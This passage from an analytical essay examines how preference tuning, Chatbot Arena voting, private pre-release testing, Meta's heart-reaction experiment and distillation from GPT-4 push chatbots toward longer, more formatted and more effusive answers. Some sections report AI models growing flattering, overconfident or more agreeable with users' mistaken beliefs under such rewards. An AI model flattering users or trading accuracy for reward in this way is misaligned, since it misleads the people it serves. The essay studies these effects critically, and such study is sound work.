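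In the exact solution, tuning multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), so the effect compounds when each round starts from the previous round's model. In the ideal case, three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.033. A developer who tunes each release from the previous one can therefore keep increasing a style feature even if raters' tastes never change and each round changes the model only slightly.

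Dividing the 32-word gap between winning and losing answers on Chatbot Arena by a β of 0.1 gives an estimate of 320 words for how much tuning on the site's votes could have lengthened answers. The average answer on the site grew by about that much between 2024 and 2025, but the match is partly luck. Arena's pairs come from different models, whose answers vary more in length than one model's answers to the same prompt, so the real shift would be smaller. Developers also haven't published their values of β or the scale of their rewards. The calculation shows only that weak preferences could produce a change of that size.

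### Newer reward models and judges

The early experiments used small models and reward models that are now outdated. Later work has found that some of the biases persist, but length bias has become much less uniform.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three commercial models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one version in each pair was longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models chose the more list-like version 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer one 60.1 per cent. In the reward models' training data, people had picked the answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer had one.

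The figures of 65.5 and 89.5 per cent come from different pairs, so the rise doesn't by itself show amplification. In the training data, answers with and without lists also differ in content, which can outweigh the layout. In the rewritten pairs, the layout is nearly the only difference, and people, like the reward models, mostly preferred the structured version. Reward models and people disagreed least about structure, in about 15 per cent of cases, and disagreed more than half the time about vagueness and technical jargon. The reward models had therefore learned a real human taste for lists, along with some preferences that people didn't share.

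*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) studied five reward models, four of them close to the best openly available. For each of a set of school maths problems, it paired an incorrect answer with either a concise correct answer, averaging 171 words, or a wordy correct one, averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or wordy. The oldest model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer ones did worse when it was wordy, because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and overcorrected.

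On ordinary prompts, with 64 candidate answers each, the absolute correlation between length and reward averaged only 0.10 across the five models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 using a similar measure. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer using a good open reward model in 2026 would get a much weaker push towards long answers.

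The reward models' bias against uncertainty was more consistent. When a correct answer began with words like "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Tuning on such rewards would make assistants sound more confident, which fits the rise in assertive answers on Chatbot Arena. Correcting one bias can strengthen another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty while tuning a small Llama model with one of the same reward models, the answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

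Language models used as judges still tend to favour longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when human annotators rated two answers equally good but the judge model preferred one, it picked the longer answer 68.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 53.6 per cent in Yoruba to 79.4 per cent in Spanish. GPT-4o mini favoured long answers considerably more than people did, while two smaller models favoured them slightly less. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also finds that both judges and reward models are still biased towards length and attractive presentation, although reward models trained on larger and better-curated data are less affected by superficial changes.

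### Where the effect weakens or stops

Tuning can't amplify a feature that never varies across the original model's answers. Shapira and colleagues show that for a feature an answer either has or lacks, tuning shifts the share of answers with that feature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the original model's share. This product is largest when half the answers have the feature and zero when all or none do. If a model already uses bold text in nearly every answer, tuning can still add more bold phrases, but it can hardly raise the share of answers with bold text.

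There are also practical limits on length. Answers on Stack were already close to the maximum length before tuning, which Singhal and colleagues say is probably why more of the reward gain there came from other features. Raters may also value extra length less as answers grow. French voters on Compar:IA cared much less about it once answers were already long, so a reward model trained on such votes should give less additional reward for lengthening an already long answer.

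A reward slope measured on short texts is a particularly poor guide to long ones. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports slopes of 0.07 to 0.14 per token on short texts from a test about utilitarian judgements. At 0.07, ten extra tokens would double a text's odds of being preferred, which is believable for texts of a sentence or two. But a hundred extra tokens would multiply the odds by an unbelievable factor of about 1,100.

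A developer's tuning choices can remove a stylistic habit as well as strengthen it. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes, the long dashes that many readers associate with chatbots. The untuned version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words, and Meta's tuned version used none. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 and DeepSeek V3 used 6.95. The paper attributes the differences to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but comparing an untuned model with a finished one can't separate the effect of that step from the effect of the example answers used earlier in training.

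### Warmth without a leaderboard

These steps don't require a public leaderboard. They work with any source of approval, including paid raters, a judge model or a button in the developer's own app. Meta tested the last of these on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply.

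Users gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand, most often in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often when saying goodbye. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then tuned a Llama 3 70B model with repeated rounds of best-of-four sampling and a KL penalty. They trained one version for helpfulness and safety alone, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. For two other versions, they added the heart prediction, with a weight of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other.

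Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The smaller weight increased the rate of heart reactions by 9.7 per cent and the larger one by 28 per cent. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the most visible change was a "more positive and bubbly" tone. Some of the heavily tuned models repeatedly ended replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

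This is the most direct evidence that preference tuning can produce enthusiasm in a consumer assistant. The three versions differed only in the weight on the heart prediction, so that weight must have caused the change in tone. If the usual rate was one heart per thousand replies, a 28 per cent increase means about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. The model became more cheerful with everyone, although very few replies gained a heart as a result. The reward for helpfulness also fell as the weight on hearts rose.

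Judge models can also amplify a preference for style. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the three commercial judges chose the flattering version of an answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. One such answer called the user's question "insightful" and told them they were "absolutely right" to ask it. A developer who replaced human raters with a commercial judge could therefore have made an assistant more flattering than its users wanted. The four reward models were much closer to people on flattery.

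Researchers have also trained for warmth on purpose. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on warmer answers made more errors and agreed more often with users' mistaken beliefs. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth fully explains the decline. Models fine-tuned on the same conversations without the warm rewriting showed much of the same decline, which suggests that the choice of training data contributed to it. Reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy made models more empathetic but weakened their recall of facts and their honesty. Training can therefore increase warmth quite reliably, but its effect on accuracy depends on the method.

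Tuning only on Chatbot Arena's votes may encourage some forms of warmth, such as politeness, less than tuning on other preference data. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the traits that raters rewarded in several datasets. Raters in two datasets made for research favoured polite answers, but Chatbot Arena's voters apparently did not.

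## How leaderboards can influence the models that developers release

A public ranking such as Chatbot Arena can change an assistant in several ways. Developers can train a model on the site's votes, which can pass on voters' tastes in detail because the model learns from individual answers that won or lost. They can also test several versions of a model on the site and release the one with the highest rating, a method that uses only one number for each version. They can give their teams a rating to aim for, or imitate the leading model, which requires no access to the votes because anyone can visit the site and read that model's answers.

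### Training on the site's prompts and votes

Much of the public evidence on training and private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025). The paper combines records of 2 million battles, as the site calls its comparisons, and covers 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers, including the first author, worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in unusually few battles.

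Chatbot Arena accesses most companies' models by sending each user's prompt to the company's servers, so the company can keep every prompt that its models receive. A developer can learn from these prompts what Arena users ask, but needs the votes to learn which style voters prefer. Some votes are in the site's public datasets, and a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can also request up to 20 per cent of the prompts and votes from that model's battles.

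Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent. They put the combined share of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic at 62.8 per cent. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34 per cent of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3 per cent.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed several of the paper's claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the share of open models at 40.9 per cent and accused the researchers of reaching 8.8 per cent by leaving out models such as Llama and Gemma. The paper does count such models separately. It gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent for models whose weights are published under more restrictive terms, and the total of 38.6 per cent is close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said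 that it shows the best models more often to make the site better for users.

Old prompts are useful partly because people repeat them. Of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January, or 9 per cent counting near-duplicates.

To estimate how much the data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, varying the share of examples from Arena battles but keeping the amount of training the same. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Chatbot Arena's team selected from its users' questions. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

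| Share of Arena examples | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the knowledge score fell slightly. LMArena objects that the test used a fixed set of prompts and a model as the judge, whereas Chatbot Arena uses people's votes on new questions. This difference is a good reason not to treat the higher win rate as a gain in Chatbot Arena rating.

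The experiment didn't measure style either, so the table fits two explanations. A model trained on Arena examples may have learned to write longer and more formatted answers, which judge models tend to favour and a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure. It may also have become better at the kinds of task that Arena users set.

Singh and colleagues infer that companies probably use Arena data to gain an advantage, because these companies have access to the data and a high rank matters so much to them. They add that a company could benefit without training on the data directly, for example by using it to decide how much weight to give other training data or to create similar artificial examples.

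### Private tests before a release

Companies have often put unreleased models on the site under other names. In April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there without explanation. About a week later, an error message from OpenAI's systems showed that the model was OpenAI's, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 Chatbot Arena battles between January and March 2025 and looked for models that companies were testing privately. They attributed 27 to Meta, all from the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Reka had one and academic groups had none. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. The companies could publish the score of the version they preferred and keep the other scores private.

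The researchers suspect that the practice of testing several versions in parallel is older. On 14 November 2024, an experimental Gemini model took first place. OpenAI's newest version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and Google regained the lead with another Gemini model a day later. They argue that a company could hardly lead twice in a week without such parallel testing. That is plausible, but the dates alone don't show how many versions Google had tested or why it released those two.

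LMArena confirms that private testing took place but denies that it was secret or a privilege. It says its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard, which they say they submitted for the study.

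The larger disagreement is over how much a company gains by testing many versions and publishing the best score. Singh and colleagues simulated this with versions whose strengths varied around an average rating of 1200. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. The two figures can't come from the same set-up, because the best of twenty should score higher than the best of ten.

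*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that gives Chatbot Arena's side, objects that the result depends entirely on how large a difference the researchers assumed between the versions. It also says that a version may come out on top either because it was lucky in its votes or because voters really prefer its answers. The effect of luck disappears as new votes come in after the release, and the note argues that a benchmark is meant to find the version people prefer.

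To isolate the effect of luck, LMArena simulated entering 50 identical models. After 3,000 votes each, the highest score was only about 11 points above the models' true score. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A rating from 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings should be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true value.

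Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real site. They entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice and got ratings of 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Given the paper's margins of error, a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in 35, which is moderate evidence that voters preferred one version to the other.

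### Why choosing by votes also selects for style

Voters' lasting preferences affect style more than luck does. If a version wins partly because voters like its longer answers, a developer who releases that version gives users longer answers.

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model. Their answers average 700 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100 tokens between versions. Every extra 100 tokens adds 10 points to a version's rating. This is about the effect in Caoui's demand model, where 1,200 extra tokens roughly doubled an answer's odds of winning. Differences in quality, which are unrelated to length, add variation with a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance in the votes adds variation with a standard deviation of 6 points.

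The ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10² + 6²), or about 23 points. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the length of the winning version exceeds the average by

$$\text{extra length} = m_N \times \frac{\text{covariance of length and rating}}{\text{standard deviation of ratings}}$$

Here $m_N$ is the average value, in standard deviations, of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve. For ten versions, it is 1.54. The covariance is 0.1 × 100², or 1,000, so the winner's answers average about 66 tokens longer than a typical version's. Its rating is about 36 points higher, of which 27 come from quality, 7 from length and 2 from luck.

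This is a good result for the developer, and it supports LMArena's view that such tests mostly find better models. But the balance changes if the versions are nearly equal in quality, as in the last column below, where the standard deviation of quality is 5 points instead of 20.

| Versions tested | Extra tokens, quality varies | Extra tokens, quality nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 67 |
| 10 | 66 | 121 |
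| 27 | 86 | 157 |

With ten nearly equal versions, the winner scores about 20 points above the average, and 12 of those points come from length. This case may be common, since Singh and colleagues say that developers typically end up with several candidates that are good at different tasks but similar overall, and that a clear lead on a leaderboard can settle the choice between them.

This can happen even if nobody at the company wants longer answers. Testing more versions in each round has diminishing returns, but the added length accumulates over repeated rounds. If the developer builds each new model from the previous winner and the new versions vary just as much, five rounds with ten nearly equal versions would add about 600 tokens. The spreads in this example are invented, and real versions may differ in length much less. Part of the estimated value of length may also reflect better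 content.

The proposed reforms would affect this selection in different ways. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. The new votes remove the effect of luck on the score, but the chosen version's answers are still longer. Singh and colleagues suggested that the site limit private versions, for example to three at a time, and publish every score. In the example, testing 3 versions instead of 27 would cut the extra length by more than half. Style control would reduce it more directly if developers chose versions by the adjusted rating.

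### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-documented case of a model made to please voters involves Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta published on 5 April 2025. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard listed "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rating was 1417, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explains that this was a conversational variant, not the model that people could download.

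Some users noticed that the experimental and downloadable versions behaved differently. On 8 April, Willison quoted a statement in which Chatbot Arena said that Meta's reading of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The statement said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Chatbot Arena released more than 2,000 of that version's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and changed its rules.

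According to heise online, however, Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. The rules had not specifically forbidden custom versions. The name did include the word "Experimental", but users could not tell from it that the rating belonged to a model they couldn't have.

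The released battles contained long answers with plenty of formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A reader's comment on the blog thezvi parodied these answers with a recipe for winning that called for praising the user first, answering a simple question with a thousand words or more, and packing the answer with emojis, pointless lists and bold text.

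*Feedback Forensics* measured more carefully how the two versions differed. The researchers gave the downloadable Maverick the prompts from the released battles, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether its answer or the experimental version's showed more of each trait. A trait's score is the share of pairs in which the experimental version showed more of it, minus the share in which the downloadable version did.

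| Trait | Experimental version compared with the downloadable one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| Engages more actively with the user | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | 0.94 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |
| More concise | −0.75 |

A score of 0.97 means the experimental version was wordier in at least 97 per cent of pairs, but it doesn't measure how much wordier. On the same measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 for verbosity and 0.36 for enthusiasm against GPT-4o, although on a different set of prompts. The two Mavericks therefore seem to have differed more consistently in style than leading models from rival companies.

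Voters had favoured some of these traits, but much less strongly. In a sample of Chatbot Arena votes from summer 2024, *Feedback Forensics* gives scores of 0.17 for structured formatting and 0.16 for verbosity. A score of 1 would mean that the answer with more of the trait always won. Enthusiasm was not among the five most favoured traits.

Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that when the downloadable version of Maverick joined the leaderboard, it ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, describes a fall from 2nd to 32nd place. He takes this as a sign that users might really prefer long answers full of emojis.

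The drop shows that Meta's custom tuning won the model many more votes, but not how much of that gain came from style, because the tuning could also have made the answers more useful in conversation. Earlier votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that length contributed much more than emojis.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, discussed the episode on a podcast a few weeks later, in remarks that Willison quotes. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning. He had a reason to play down the leaderboard, since the released model had just done badly on it, but his remarks are a rare public statement from a developer that it could tune a model for votes and had done so.

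The Maverick case shows how far a developer can push a model's style to win votes, but it is weaker evidence about what reached users. Meta did not offer the chattiest version for download, so people who built products on the open model got the plainer one.

### Ratings as targets

A company can also let ratings guide its work without training on votes or choosing among private versions. A team that has to reach a certain rating will try many changes and keep those that raise it, which may include making answers longer.

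Little public evidence shows what targets companies set internally, but their incentive to score well is easier to see. Meta advertised the experimental Maverick's score when it launched Llama 4, and LMArena encourages developers to use the site to identify their best models. High ratings also didn't always match people's experience. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest but disappointed him in use, while Claude 3.5, which he found among the best, ranked much lower. He also noticed small models with little knowledge of the world near the top. These are one expert's impressions, but they are what one would expect if some developers had worked harder on their ratings than others.

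Zuckerberg called many benchmarks "quite easily gameable" and said that Meta would judge its models mainly through its own products, using what people say they want and what their behaviour reveals. A developer that did this would no longer depend on the tastes of Arena's voters, but feedback from its own users could still make its models more effusive, as happened without any leaderboard in Meta's experiment with heart reactions.

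A model could earn a high rating without increasing every popular stylistic feature. In March 2025 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o that listed "fewer emojis" among the changes, and the new version moved to second place on Chatbot Arena and stayed there after style control. However, it also used more headings and bold text than any other OpenAI model in Caoui's data.

### Copying the leader's style

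Imitation is the hardest route to document, because a company that copies another's layout has no reason to announce it. Companies can copy a style because they control how their models are trained, and Goedecke thinks they are well aware that voters favor friendly answers with emojis. But this doesn't prove that any company copied another.

If companies had copied the top-ranked model, their own models should have become more like it. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Chatbot Arena in April 2025. *Feedback Forensics* compared it and several rivals with GPT-4o on 500 English prompts from the site. As with Maverick, a score of zero means the model showed a trait about as often as GPT-4o did.

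| Model | More verbose | More bold and italic text | Compliments the user's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | −0.26 | −0.42 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | −0.04 | 0.32 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5, chat version (August 2025) | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The chat version of GPT-5 used bold text about as consistently as Gemini, and Anthropic's models also came to use it much more consistently. A Gemini model judged the answers, but a Claude model that judged the same answers also found that bold text increased in the Claude series. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as wordy as GPT-4o, far less wordy than Gemini, and hardly ever complimented the user, so any copying must have been limited to some features of style.

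The similarity in bold text could also have come from raters with the same tastes or reward models with the same biases. Claude Sonnet 4 used much more bold text than its predecessor, but Anthropic is less likely to have directly imitated Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out only two months earlier. Anthropic would have had very little time to notice the new leader's style, retrain its model to match and test the result.

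## How GPT-4's style spread through synthetic training data

A developer can also take on another assistant's style without meaning to, by training on that assistant's answers. Synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training, became popular in 2023 because it costs far less than paying people to write. The developer collects prompts, has ChatGPT or GPT-4 answer them or score other models' answers, and fine-tunes a smaller model on the result. The smaller model can then pick up habits such as using bullet points, even if nobody involved prefers them.

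OpenAI's style can reach another company's model in three ways. The model can imitate answers that ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote. It can learn to prefer the kind of answer that GPT-4 scores highly, whoever wrote it. Or it can learn from assistants' answers that people have posted on the web pages used in its pretraining.

### Imitating answers

Fine-tuning on example answers makes every token in them more probable. If T is the model that wrote the examples (the teacher) and π is the model in training (the student), the student learns by minimising

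$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\,[\log \pi(y)]$$

This loss is smallest when the student gives each answer the same probability as the teacher. Suppose 70 per cent of the teacher's answers contain a list and the student uses one with probability q. The part of the loss that depends on q is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is 1.47 at q = 0.13, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. Training therefore raises the student's rate to the teacher's, and the loss grows if the rate goes higher. Preference tuning has no such stopping point, because it multiplies the odds of answers that score well.

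Alpaca was an early model of this kind. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned it from Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples for less than $600. The examples came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, not from ChatGPT or GPT-4 (Stanford CRFM, 2023), so Alpaca did more to spread the method than to spread ChatGPT's style.

Vicuna followed later the same month, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports a training cost of around $300 and claims that the model reached more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4 in what LMSYS calls a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

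### Style transfers more easily than knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues responded to claims like Vicuna's by testing what models learn from imitation. They combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT answers from a research collection and two Discord servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of this data, up to 150 million tokens.

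To measure style, they compared each model's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, so they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first. The last column shows this comparison, which is a realistic ceiling on how closely a student model can match ChatGPT's style.

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
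|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap with ChatGPT's words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The smallest amount of data in the table was enough for the student to pick up ChatGPT's tone. With the largest amount, when ChatGPT used a list, the student did too, almost as reliably as ChatGPT itself. This measure doesn't penalise extra lists, so a model that put a list in every answer would score 100 per cent. A high correlation in length is harder to get by doing the same thing in every answer, because the student has to write more where ChatGPT wrote more. But doubling the length of every student answer wouldn't change the correlation,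 so the table doesn't show whether the students matched ChatGPT's average length.

Imitating ChatGPT didn't give models its knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model can't acquire ChatGPT's knowledge from imitation data perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data. A model can learn style from much less text, presumably because thousands of examples repeat the same layout and tone, whereas a particular fact may appear only once.

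Crowd workers nevertheless rated about 70 per cent of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. In one example, the student's explanation of a reinforcement learning method was entirely wrong, although it had an opening overview, a list and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT's did.

Imitation can, however, transfer an ability if the examples concentrate on it. When the researchers trained the same LLaMA model only on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27. Developers have since used imitation to pass on reasoning skills, for instance from DeepSeek-R1 to much smaller models. Gudibande and colleagues also expected that a company whose base model was as good as a rival's could easily copy the rival's persona. Large developers may therefore have been able to adopt ChatGPT's style without the loss of accuracy seen in the small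 models of 2023.

### Training on GPT-4's scores

Zephyr, a small model from October 2023, was trained both by imitation and on GPT-4's judgements. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first trained Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. The team filtered out such answers, along with other unhelpful ones, and kept about 200,000 dialogues. Developers can remove an inherited habit this way if they notice it, but they are unlikely to remove one that looks like good writing.

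The next step used UltraFeedback, an open dataset of scored answers. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4, rather than human raters, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, Zephyr's developers took the answer with the highest average score as the winner and one of the other three as the loser, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

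The pool included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. If every model was equally likely to be picked, about 43 per cent of the prompts had an answer from at least one of the two. The pool also included Alpaca, Vicuna and other models trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Many of the winning answers were therefore probably in an OpenAI style, and a model that learned to prefer them was also partly imitating that style.

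Cui and colleagues tried to keep style separate from quality by choosing models of several sizes from the same families, so that a family's typical style would appear in both good and bad answers. This should stop a reward model from treating one family's style as a sign of quality, but it doesn't help if GPT-4 gives higher scores to answers that look thorough. The answers were also long for the time, averaging 305 tokens, compared with 221 in OASST1, 188 in WebGPT and 95 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, three datasets rated by humans.

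The Zephyr team compared two uses of the scores. After a first round of imitation, the model scored 6.64 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 marks. Further imitation of the top-scoring UltraFeedback answers lowered this to 6.19, while DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers raised it to 7.00. Including the lower-scoring answers evidently helped raise the model's marks from GPT-4. It is less clear how much the answers improved by any other standard because, as Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-4 gives higher marks to wordy answers and to models distilled from it.

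The team also published a few answers from before and after DPO. Asked how much a start-up had spent over two years, the earlier model gave a wrong answer in one sentence, while the later one showed its working in three sentences and reached the right total. Asked to "roast" the user, the earlier model produced insults, and the later one offered "constructive criticism" in longer numbered points. These samples, the first of which the team describes as cherry-picked, suggest that DPO can change length, correctness and politeness at the same time.

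A model trained on GPT-4's scores learns the style that GPT-4 scores highly, which may differ from the style GPT-4 writes in. Since GPT-4 Turbo favoured emojis when judging answers, a model trained on its scores could use more of them than GPT-4 did.

### Assistants' answers in pretraining data

The pretraining route is the hardest to test. By spring 2023, people had posted so many ChatGPT conversations online that Gudibande and colleagues could collect their data without using OpenAI's service. A company that gathers web pages for pretraining will pick up some of the same text, and later collections presumably contain more of it.

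Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, offer indirect evidence on how much comes from pretraining. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been fine-tuned, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors concerned the five test topics, but the model still developed a favourite comparison for four of them, such as a river for time.

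They then added one unusual metaphor for each topic, such as comparing time to a sandwich. The model adopted none of these, and 48 per cent of its metaphors for time still used a river. It adopted the sandwich only after five to seven examples, whereas one extra example of a comparison it already tended to use had a clear effect. With certain prompts, base models converged on similar ideas without any fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly reveals and strengthens tendencies from pretraining.

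This competes with distillation as an explanation for models' similar ideas, but much less as an explanation for their similar layouts. The model readily learned the form of the metaphors from 30 examples, and a fine-tuning set written by ChatGPT repeats ChatGPT's formatting thousands of times. The researchers' sample answers also show more bold text after reinforcement learning than after the first fine-tuning, although the ideas were already very similar by then.

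The experiments also don't show where the pretraining tendencies came from. A 2024 model may produce the river metaphor because people have used it for centuries, or partly because the web pages in its pretraining data included chatbots' metaphors. Running the same prompts on base models from before and after ChatGPT's release would help separate these explanations.

### Telling assistants apart

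Distillation did not make assistants identical. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* reports that a classifier could tell which of five models had written an answer 97.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each, and tested it on new ones.

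They repeated the test with parts of the answers removed or rewritten to find out where the differences lay. GPT-4o mini did the rewriting.

| What the classifier received | Correct |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| The words, without punctuation or Markdown | 95.1% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A paraphrase | 91.4% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| The Markdown elements only | 73.1% |
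| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |

Vocabulary was more distinctive than layout. ChatGPT tended to use "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to write "based on" and "according to". Paraphrasing removes many of these words but leaves a long, detailed answer long and detailed, which the classifier could detect. It could identify the model even from summaries more than half the time, because they kept enough of each model's choice of content.

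A small but consistent habit is enough to identify a model, so accuracy can be high even when assistants differ only slightly. The first token alone gave an accuracy of around 50 per cent. The result rules out identical styles, but several companies' models could still have all moved towards the same kind of answer.

The same work also tested directly whether models inherit style from their training data. The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same UltraChat dialogues from ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5 per cent to 59.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Conversely, they trained two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time. Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is strong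 evidence that a model takes its style from whichever model wrote its examples.

### Which models resemble ChatGPT

The researchers also looked for similarities among released models. They trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written an answer, then gave it answers from a sixth. It attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok-2's answers to ChatGPT, and tended to attribute Claude's and Gemini's to ChatGPT too.

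This looks like a sign of distillation, but the classifier could only assign the text to one of the five, so its result shows only the closest match among them. A classifier trained on output from both Grok and ChatGPT told them apart 97.7 per cent of the time, and the figure for Claude and ChatGPT was 99.3 per cent.

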